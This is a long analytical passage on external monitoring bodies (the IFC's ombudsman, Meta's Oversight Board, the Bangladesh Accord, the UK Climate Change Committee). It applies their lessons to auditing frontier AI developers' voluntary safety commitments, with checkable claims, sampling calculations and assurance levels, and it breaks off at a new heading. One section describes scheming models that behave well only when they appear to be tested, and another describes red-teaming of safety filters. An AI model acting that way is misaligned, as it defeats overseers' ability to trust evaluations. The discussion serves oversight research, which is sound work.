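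The Cambodian case began in February 2022, when two local organisations complained on behalf of people who had borrowed from six lenders. The borrowers alleged that deceptive lending and threatening debt collection had made them lose land and left their families short of food. IFC had financed all six lenders, directly or through investment funds. The lenders specialised in microfinance, small loans to people whom ordinary banks usually turn away, but the average loan in Cambodia grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67% to 188% of the country's annual output per person, according to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025).

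In June 2023, IFC's managers asked the directors to review CAO's decision to investigate, then withdrew the request a month later, according to the case history in CAO's *Cambodia*. CAO's report, delivered to the directors in October 2025, concluded that IFC had known about the risk of excessive debt but had treated harm to borrowers as outside its environmental and social policies. IFC had therefore not assessed borrowers as a vulnerable group, examined the effects on Indigenous people's communal land, or checked whether the lenders' complaint procedures worked. CAO linked these omissions to the harm the 18 complainants had suffered, and made seven recommendations.

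IFC's managers accepted that the harm was serious but denied that they had broken any policy. In IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026), they argued that the Sustainability Framework covers what borrowers do with the money, not the loan itself. Under this reading, if a farmer borrows to grow cassava, IFC has to consider how the cassava field affects workers and neighbours. Whether the farmer can repay the loan is a matter of consumer protection, which IFC handles under separate standards. They said CAO was exceeding its mandate by trying to widen the policy and apply the wider version retroactively.

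A footnote in the policy supports the managers' argument by defining social impacts as those on the "surrounding community and workers". The managers had also held this position since November 2022, long before CAO reached its finding. CAO relied on broader passages, in which IFC undertakes to "do no harm" and to keep the costs of development from falling disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people. Other development banks differ on the question. The managers cited two whose environmental and social policies limit consumer protection to product safety, and acknowledged that the European Investment Bank includes more. Both readings are defensible, and the outcome depended on who had the authority to choose between them.

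The directors sided with the managers. They approved the management report on 23 June 2026, and in a statement that IFC (2026) released the next day they declared that there had been "no policy noncompliance". They gave no argument for this conclusion. They described the benefits of microfinance, including the 1.7 million farmers that IFC's Cambodian clients had reached, but these benefits have no bearing on whether IFC kept its promises. The closest thing to a rationale is the managers' argument about scope, which the directors approved as part of the report without saying whether they agreed with it. They also decided to consider, at the next update of the Sustainability Framework, whether it should cover any part of consumer protection.

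CAO's policy lets the directors overturn a decision to investigate, but only on narrow procedural grounds. Its compliance procedure has no step for reversing a finding. But the directors also have final authority to interpret the policy, so CAO had no higher body to appeal to.

The director general resigned the day after the directors' statement. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, Ferretti (2026) wrote that she had decided to resign in the wake of the directors' decision, but did not elaborate. Her protection against dismissal was of little use because the directors could reject her office's work without dismissing her. Her post was probably going to disappear anyway. The World Bank had announced that it would merge CAO with two other accountability offices, and by 9 June it was recruiting someone to run the combined office, according to a second statement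 from IFC (2026).

The directors then told CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until they had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) published the instruction on 6 July and listed ten related cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. Arna Hartmann, a specialist in development banks at Johns Hopkins University, told ICIJ that such a step was "unheard of". The suspension damaged monitoring more than the rejection of one finding did, because it prevented CAO from making similar findings about other loans.

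IFC will still hire a local facilitator to help the 18 complainants seek easier repayment terms, and CAO will monitor this help. The directors called the plan an exception, so it sets no precedent. They also told CAO to ask 11 complainants in other Cambodian cases whether they would accept the same support without an investigation. Some borrowers may find this offer worth accepting, but CAO will not determine whether IFC followed its policies in any case that ends this way.

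Human Rights Watch (2026) said that IFC had failed a critical test of accountability. More than 100 organisations and experts questioned the decision, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026). A July statement on the website of Both ENDS, a Dutch environmental group, accused the directors of contradicting CAO "without any evidence". This goes too far, since the managers had made a detailed case, but the directors invited the charge by not explaining their decision. Bank Information Center's *BIC's Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) made the most useful criticism, which is procedural: rejecting the finding also freed the managers from any obligation to draw up an action plan.

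Open rejection is rare, which is why so many critics called it unprecedented. IFC has more often accepted a finding and then done only part of what CAO recommended. In March 2026 the directors approved a plan for an earlier group of Cambodian investments, in which CAO had found that communities lost land and livelihoods. CAO had recommended both remedies for the communities and changes to IFC's general practice, but the plan contained only the changes, according to the case history for those investments in CAO's *Cambodia*. In India, CAO published an audit of the Tata Mundra power plant in 2013 and stopped monitoring in 2025, after concluding that IFC's actions still did not adequately address its findings.

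The same advisory power has sometimes produced quick results. After CAO criticised IFC's support for the palm oil company Wilmar in 2009, the World Bank's president suspended new palm oil investments until the group had a strategy for them. In 2024 the directors approved a plan under which IFC would pay for a programme for survivors of child sexual abuse at a chain of Kenyan schools it had backed. In each case CAO depended on someone senior wanting to act, and it could not compel action without that support.

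### Complaints to sixteen similar bodies

Accountability Counsel, a nonprofit that supports people harmed by development projects, tried to measure how often such bodies secure a remedy, which a few well-known cases cannot show. Its study, *Accountability in action or inaction?*, covers all 2,270 complaints filed through 2022 with 16 accountability offices at development banks and similar institutions, including CAO. For each complaint, the researchers looked for a commitment by the bank or its client and for evidence that someone had carried it out.

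Only 15% of closed complaints led to any identifiable commitment, and 10% to a completed one. Among complaints that the offices accepted as eligible, 46% led to a commitment and 31% to the completion of at least one. The researchers describe implementation as a critical bottleneck, but more complaints fail before any commitment is made. More than half of eligible complaints never secured a commitment, while about two-thirds of those that did saw at least one completed, so a monitor that can only check agreed actions will miss most of these failures.

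Some of the rejected complaints were presumably outside an office's remit, so the 15% makes the offices look worse than they are. The 31% probably overstates their success, because a case counts even if the bank completed one small commitment and abandoned the rest. For the World Bank's Inspection Panel, the information on what the bank did comes from the bank's own managers, and in most cases nobody independent has verified it. Accountability Counsel, which counted the outcomes, campaigns for stronger remedies, but the offices do not systematically publish these outcomes themselves, and no better figures seem to exist.

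The researchers also conducted 45 interviews about 25 complaints chosen because they seemed to have ended well, but even some of these interviewees were disappointed. In *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, an earlier summary of the project, a union representative from the Middle East and North Africa region describes monitors who concluded that a company had met every obligation when, according to the representative, it had only done the paperwork. Nigeria's polio surveys had a similar fault when they counted ink on children's fingers as proof of vaccination.

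### Binding rulings on single posts

Meta created the Oversight Board after several public crises over what it allowed on its platforms. Both users and Meta can refer cases to the Board. Meta has promised in the Board's charter to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly, normally within 60 days, but it can reject them.

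Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take money back from the trust after a ruling it dislikes, but the trust does not oblige it to keep adding money, so the Board's long-term future still depends on the company.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Board's binding and advisory powers. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on his Facebook page. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June the Board issued a binding decision that the video had to come down, and Meta removed it. The Board also made an advisory recommendation that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta refused in August, saying that a suspension would not be consistent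 with its policies.

Removing one video also did Meta little harm, while suspending a head of government could have harmed its position in Cambodia. The Cambodian government had already barred the Board's members from entering the country. A board that can bind a company only on small matters may therefore get very high compliance without constraining the company much.

Meta's larger decisions lie outside the Board's binding power. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board could make recommendations, but its rulings on individual posts could not reverse the changes.

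Two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), give the latest figures in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". This is a high share for advice, and well above what CAO's complainants could expect. But it is the Board's own count and includes partial adoption, so Meta may have left out the most demanding part of a recommendation counted as adopted. The Board has also had to rely on Meta's word for some of the changes, because outsiders cannot see how the company's internal systems work.

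Yoshino and Lemos wrote their article as advice to frontier AI companies, and they recommend a body much like their own Board. It would make specific decisions and publish its reasons, and the company would have to reply publicly to both binding decisions and advice. The company could not withdraw the body's funding, and members would serve fixed, staggered terms and be removed only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in presenting their Board as a model, although they concede that it is "far from perfect". Protected funding and published reasons would be useful to almost any monitor. Their claim that AI companies pose fundamentally the same governance problem is weaker, because an order to hold back a model could cost a developer far more than any ruling on a post has cost Meta. The Board's record does not show whether a company would obey such an expensive ruling.

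### A contract that unions could enforce

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Commercial auditors had inspected factories in the building but had not warned about its structure. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that more than 200 brands eventually joined.

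The brands paid for an inspectorate that was independent of them. Its engineers examined about 1,600 factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards, and the Accord published the results with a repair plan and deadlines for each factory. Any factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every signatory. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if they believed it had not done so. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Accord, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

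The unions used arbitration twice. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and of not helping the suppliers pay for the repairs. In 2017 the tribunal rejected the brands' objection that the cases were inadmissible, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the contract, and the brands' names remain confidential. Still, the unions got a company that had been resisting them to pay towards repairs, which neither CAO nor the polio board can do.

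By the end of the first contract in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that inspectors found on their first visits, and by 2020 they had fixed more than 90%. These are the Accord's own statistics, but its engineers returned to the factories to check each repair, and a fire door or a strengthened column is difficult to fake. But most factories missed their original deadlines, and expensive items such as fire detection systems took longest.

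Arbitration may have contributed less to factory repairs than its supporters claim. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, instead of signing the Accord. The Alliance also inspected factories and cut off those that would not make repairs, but unions could not take its members to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The comparison is imperfect because several hundred factories supplied members of both schemes, so the Alliance benefited from pressure that the Accord applied. Even so, the similar results suggest that inspections and the threat of lost orders brought about much of the repair work. The right to arbitrate mattered most against brands that were not doing their share.

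The Bangladeshi state and the factory owners' association had not signed the contract, so it did not bind them, and both wanted the foreign inspectors to leave. After a court case, the Accord agreed in 2019 to hand its work in the country to a local council on which factory owners have seats. The council took over in June 2020.

### Advice that ministers have to answer

The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act 2008 limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions through successive five-year carbon budgets. It also created the Climate Change Committee, a board of experts that recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers must respond to the annual report by 15 October, and must publish their reasons if they set a budget at a different level from the one recommended. The polio programme's reviewers have wanted a similar legal duty to respond by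 a set date for years.

The duty has worked best on targets. Governments of different parties set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the Committee advised. They have followed its advice on how to meet the budgets less closely. Ministers had to reply to the Committee's reports but did not have to agree with them. In September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, and the Committee warned that the change would make the targets harder to reach.

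Courts became involved because the Act separately requires the responsible minister to prepare policies that he or she considers will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, and to set them out for Parliament. In 2022 three campaign groups, Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project, persuaded the High Court that the government's Net Zero Strategy did not meet this duty. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the emission cuts required by the sixth budget. The minister had approved the strategy without seeing how much each policy would contribute, and the government had not told Parliament about the shortfall. The judge ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

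The government met that date, and the same groups sued again. In May 2024 the High Court ruled the replacement plan unlawful as well. The minister had approved it on the assumption that every policy would deliver in full, without enough information about the risk that some would not. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

The Committee did not bring either case. Its public assessments helped the campaigners show how uncertain the government's policies were, but the judges enforced the minister's duty to plan and did not order anyone to follow the Committee's advice. They also examined how the minister had reached a decision, not whether the policies were good. A government can satisfy such a court by giving a minister better information and being franker with Parliament, which is useful but does not cut emissions by itself.

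Results have been mixed. The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, with help from a recession and then the pandemic. In 2024 the Committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed to reach the 2030 target. A year later it put the share at 38%. Two court defeats had improved the government's written plans more than its prospects of carrying them out. The legal duties also depend on Parliament's continued support, and the Conservative Party, which was in government during both cases, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act.

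### Comparing powers and results

| Body | Main power | Outcome of the case | Best figures on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance Advisor Ombudsman | Findings that IFC's directors can reject | The directors denied any breach and suspended related cases, but offered help to 18 complainants | 46% of eligible complaints to 16 such bodies led to a commitment; 31% led to a completed one |
| Oversight Board | Binding rulings on single posts; advice on policy | Meta removed Hun Sen's video but refused to suspend his accounts | Meta adopted about 75% of recommendations wholly or partly, by the Board's count |
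| Bangladesh Accord | A contract with inspections, published reports and arbitration | Two brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million | Factories fixed more than 90% of the hazards first found by 2020, many of them late |
| Climate Change Committee | Advice that ministers must answer; courts enforce a separate duty to plan | The government had to replace two unlawful plans | The country met three carbon budgets; in 2025 credible plans covered 38% of the cuts needed by 2030 |

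The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the four bodies. An engineer can confirm that a factory has installed a fire door, while the effect of a climate policy may take a decade to appear. The table suggests that organisations comply more readily when refusing has a definite cost, such as a lost contract or an arbitration award. But the organisations were not assigned monitors at random, so the pattern is difficult to interpret.

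An organisation that accepts a strong monitor may already be more willing than others to keep its promises, and that willingness could explain some of the results credited to the monitor. The brands that signed the Accord had just seen more than 1,100 people die in their industry, and some would have spent money on safety under a weaker agreement, as members of the Alliance did. Meta agreed to binding rulings on posts but not on policy, so it had chosen to be bound where compliance would be easy. Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously, when all the main parties wanted to cut emissions.

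The opposite bias is also possible. Governments and campaigners tend to demand strong monitoring powers over the organisations they trust least, so a monitor may look ineffective because its subject is difficult, even if it prevents a great deal of harm. Four cases are too few to correct for either bias. Comparisons within one organisation are more informative because its general attitude stays roughly the same. Meta's two answers about Hun Sen are the clearest example here, although the request it refused was also the more demanding one.

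Among frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI also volunteered to admit outside evaluators, so even a good record at those companies would be weak evidence of how a developer that had refused would behave under a monitor it had not chosen.

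## Turning a promise into statements that can be checked

The dispute over the Cambodian loans was about what IFC had promised, and nobody with authority settled that question until the investigation was over. A monitoring body for frontier developers can avoid some such disputes by deciding what each promise means before it looks at any evidence. It should publish its interpretation so that developers can object before it makes a finding.

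The monitor first records the exact text of the promise and its date, then splits the text into claims that could each be true or false independently of the others. For each claim, it names the evidence that would show it to be true and the evidence that would show it to be false. It then sets a deadline and gives the claim a status after the deadline passes.

The exact text of a commitment should be recorded because a small change of wording can alter what a company has promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues quote two versions of the 2023 commitments. The July version covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, such as GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. If a company's next model was better than its last one but weaker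 than GPT-4, only the September text covered it and committed the company to testing it before release.

Many promises have no deadline, so the monitor has to propose one and make clear that it chose the date itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it, which seems a reasonable default.

The polio board's labels describe progress towards a milestone, and developers' promises need a slightly different set. "Met" and "not met" are for claims the evidence settles, and "not yet due" is for claims whose deadline has not passed. "Unverified" means the monitor could not get enough evidence to decide. Without this label, the monitor would have to treat missing evidence as either compliance or a breach. Some developers might withhold documents to get "unverified" instead of "not met", so the monitor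 should list beside the label what it asked for and did not receive.

### The Accord's clause on outside auditors

The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, contains a promise that can be turned into checkable statements. In the text that The Western Journal reproduces, each company undertakes to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection of problems are "operating as intended". The signatories add that their companies are "committed to doing this", which makes the clause a promise. A monitor should leave out the Accord's remark that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law, because the remark doesn't commit the companies to anything.

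The clause contains five claims. Two of them have a deadline of 31 December, the date by which the companies agreed to hire auditors. The Accord sets no date for the assessment itself, so the table includes a proposed date six months later.

| Claim | Evidence that it is true | Evidence that it is false | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has engaged an outside auditor or evaluator | A signed contract with a start date | No contract, or a contract only for advice | 31 December 2026 |
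| The auditor is independent of the company | Ownership records, payment terms and a list of all business between the two | Shared ownership, large contracts for other work, or a fee that depends on the result | 31 December 2026 |
| The auditor has carried out an assessment | A dated report and the auditor's working papers | A report that only summarises the company's own tests | 30 June 2027 (proposed) |
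| The assessment covered controls, monitoring and detection | The company's full list of safeguards, matched against those the auditor tested | Safeguards on the list that the auditor never examined | 30 June 2027 (proposed) |
| The auditor judged whether the safeguards operate as intended | A written statement of what each safeguard should do, with test results | A conclusion drawn only from policies and interviews | 30 June 2027 (proposed) |

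Independence is the hardest of these to judge, because the Accord does not define it. Desai points out that the text also does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same clause with assessments of very different quality. The monitor has to define independence itself, and should do so before it knows which auditors the companies have picked.

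One candidate comes from a public letter that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed on 18 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter sets three minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should not have other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on its findings. In her article, Desai questions the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, which suggests a further condition.

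Anthropic's case shows how the statuses would work in early December. The company announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, so the status for engaging an outside evaluator is "met". The agreement predates the Accord, so it is not evidence that the Accord changed what Anthropic did. Independence would be "unverified" until the monitor had seen what other business the two companies do together. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Direct payment breaches the letter's conditions only if it depends on the findings, which some readers will think too lenient.

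The Straits Times reported that when Anthropic announced the partnership, it was also in talks with METR about joining the evaluation. METR would use its own funding, and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's conditions do not mention personal ties, so METR could meet all of them and still face this criticism. A monitor that wants to count personal ties against an evaluator should say so in advance, because a condition added later will seem to have been written for one evaluator.

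The three claims about the assessment are not yet due, but it is already unclear whether the assessment's scope matches the Accord's clause, which is about the company's own monitoring. Accenture's work includes red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A red team can show that a model has a fault without showing whether the company's monitoring would have noticed it.

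The phrase "operating as intended" is also a problem. Business Standard notes that the Accord does not specify a single testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. Their minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, each company decides what its safeguards are intended to do, so a company that sets modest aims can easily satisfy the clause.

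### Grading companies from public documents

Wang and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores.

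The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements that let a government institute test their models.

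The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, which the researchers call substantial. But two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so 117 disagreements out of 480 is a lot for indicators that were supposed to have clear answers. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. One indicator, for example, was whether a company protects children. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, but another team could reasonably have withheld it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

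Some high scores also mean less than they seem to. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received the points even though they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%. Monitors can avoid this distortion by marking such claims "not applicable" and leaving them out of the total.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades what 12 developers promised in their safety frameworks, not what they did. The researchers, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

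The frameworks were particularly weak on independent checks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. The median across all governance criteria was 20%, whereas a framework that combined the best existing practices would score 75%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

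Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A monitor cannot turn such a sentence into a checkable claim, because nothing the company did would make it false. In California, SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

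The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, whose design was led by one of the study's co-authors. The researchers accept that a young industry will fall short of standards that other industries developed over decades. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it broke two-thirds of its promises. It scored 80% in the other study, which asked whether companies had published evidence of keeping a much looser set of commitments.

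### What public documents cannot reveal

Neither study can distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that kept it but published nothing. Wang and colleagues gave a zero in both cases. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. The 17% for weight security may therefore understate what companies do. But the need for secrecy does not fully excuse publishing nothing, because at least one company published enough to earn the point on each of the three security indicators.

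Errors in the companies' favour are harder to detect. A company needs only its own statement to earn a point, and the researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fair because it let companies control their scores by deciding what to publish. But a company could announce a safety programme, quietly abandon it and keep the point.

Published test results have a similar limitation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether someone softened or withheld bad results. Reading more of what a company has published will not solve this. Public grading is most useful as an easy way to decide what to investigate. A monitor with access to the companies could start with the 11 that scored zero on weight security and find out which had protections they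 had not described.

### Checking procedure and checking risk

Suppose a developer promises to run a filter that blocks requests for help in making biological weapons. A monitor can use logs to check that the developer followed its procedure and ran the filter on every request in a given month. Skilled testers have to try to get past the filter to find out whether it works. Establishing whether it makes an attack less likely is harder still, because that depends on what a would-be attacker could learn from other models or from a library.

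Monitors should report on procedure and on risk separately, or readers will assume that a developer that kept its promise has made its models safe. A developer can keep a promise to install a filter even if the filter stops hardly anyone, and it can miss a reporting deadline without making its models more dangerous. The polio programme withdrew the type 2 vaccine on schedule, and the withdrawal still led to outbreaks.

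Stelling and colleagues describe a way to connect the two. The developer chooses a risk indicator and a control indicator. The risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge. The control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. For the filter, it could be the share of the testers' attempts that the filter blocks. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold. The developer must also explain why that level of protection keeps the remaining risk within a limit it has stated in advance.

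A monitor can check the thresholds like any other claim and then ask experts whether the explanation is convincing. But this works only if the developer has stated a limit. All 12 companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. For now, a monitor will often be able to confirm that a safeguard was in use, but seldom that it brought the risk below an agreed level.

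### How much confidence a finding deserves

Two monitors might both mark a claim as met even though one had read a memo and the other had inspected the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word and examine more of its systems, internal processes and risks.

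AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

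Any favourable finding about a frontier developer today therefore depends partly on the developer's honesty. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from greater demand for audits. This gives them a reason to exaggerate the need for auditing, but little reason to understate how much auditors can already do.

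A finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers often change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions on which it depends and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated checks on whatever changes fastest. In the Accord example, if a company replaced its monitoring system, the claim that the system operates as intended would go back to "unverified".

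Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, also proposes assessments built around individual claims. Under a framework it published on 30 September 2026, evaluators embedded in a developer would test the developer's claims and report publicly on the results. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, it usually argues that the model is incapable of causing a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

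The evidence needed depends on the argument being made. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities and attack its safeguards, but they will find it much harder to show that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm. A model might be scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer does not want. Such a model could behave well whenever it appeared to be under test, so good behaviour in the finished model is weak evidence that it would not try to cause harm.

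For this reason Apollo Research recommends a training-run assessment, in which outsiders examine how the developer produced the model. They might look at earlier versions of the model, records of its behavior during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and the examples it learned from. They would also examine how the developer responded to warning signs, which is especially useful to a monitoring body because most commitments are about what the company does when it discovers a problem.

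Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo intends to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in making such assessments standard. Its argument is persuasive for claims about a model's hidden tendencies, but many other commitments are easier to check. For a promise to publish a safety report before release, a monitor needs only the report, its publication date and the model's release date. Demanding training records to check such commitments would waste the monitor's time and the developer's goodwill.

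### How many records to read

Some commitments cover actions that developers take thousands of times a month, such as reviewing alerts or approving staff access to model weights. No monitor can read every record, so it has to take a sample, which must be larger if the monitor wants to be able to find rarer breaches.

Let p be the share of records that contain a breach. A record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and a sample of n records is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, the monitor needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

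(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of records contain a breach, −2.9957 divided by −0.01005 is 298.07, so the monitor needs 299 records. Dividing 3 by p, the share of records that contain a breach, gives approximately the same number.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only 60%, the chance that a given record leads to a discovery falls from 1% to 0.6%, and 0.6% replaces p in the calculation.

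| Share of records with a breach | Share of breaches that reviewers recognise | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 60% | 498 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 4,992 |

The monitor can estimate the recognition rate by adding records that contain known breaches to the reviewers' pile and counting how many the reviewers catch. The total number of records has little effect on how many the monitor must read. With only 1,000 records, ten of them containing breaches, the monitor would still need to read 258.

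Finding no breaches in a sample of 299 records makes a breach rate of 1% or more unlikely, but it does not show that the developer has had no breaches. A sample of this size would miss every breach about 22% of the time if the true rate were 0.5%, and about 74% of the time if it were 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a developer with a million records would have 1,000 breaches, so the monitor should decide beforehand what rate it would consider serious and publish that rate with the result.

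The calculation is valid only if the records are drawn at random, so that each has the same chance of selection. If the developer picks them, it may hand over only clean records, either on purpose or because it sends the files that are in good order. The sample will then be clean whatever the true rate is, and the monitor learns no more from reading 3,000 such records than from reading 299.

A random sample from an incomplete list cannot include an event that nobody logged. The monitor should therefore obtain a numbered index of all the records, choose which ones to check itself, and compare the total with a count from a separate system. For safety tests, it could compare the index with the computing time the tests used.

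The monitor should also sample individual records from the whole period. Reading all the logs for three randomly chosen days is more convenient, but it would probably miss breaches that happened in a rushed week before a launch, however many records those days contain. Rare and important events should all be checked, not sampled. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so a monitor can check the promised tests for every one.

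### When the promise changes

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company made the change to avoid slowing its development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

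The argument for such a condition is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones carry on and overtake it. But a pledge to pause is most valuable when competition makes it hard to pause, which is when the new version releases Anthropic from it. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could weaken their standards together, since each could point to the others.

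The new condition is also harder to check, because a monitor would need a definition of "significant" and would have to know how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends on unreleased models at other companies. Testing the old pledge required evidence from inside Anthropic about its safeguards and whether it had stopped work.

A monitor should let a developer revise its promises, because some will turn out to be mistaken and others will become obsolete. But it should keep every version and judge the company's conduct by the one in force at the time. It should mark dropped promises as "withdrawn" and record the date and the company's reasons. If the monitor deleted them instead, a company could improve its record by dropping any promise it was about to break.

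Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had become weaker or less specific without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them. Timing can also help, since a company is probably reconsidering its policy if it drops a pledge a year before it could apply, but may be escaping an obligation if it does so a week before a release. Monitors have to update their work when a promise changes. Anthropic's top score of 34%, for example, dates from December 2025 and applies to a policy the company has since replaced.

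A promise withdrawn from one document may remain in another. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which include a promise to hold back a model whose risk exceeds the company's stated limit. Anthropic did not cancel that promise by rewriting its own policy. It can still change the limit, but a monitor that had recorded both texts could ask the company how it reconciles them.

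## Choosing who appoints, pays and removes the monitors

A monitor chosen and paid by a developer may lose its next contract if it questions the developer about a withdrawn promise. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors measuring the factories' pollution.

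### Pollution audits in Gujarat

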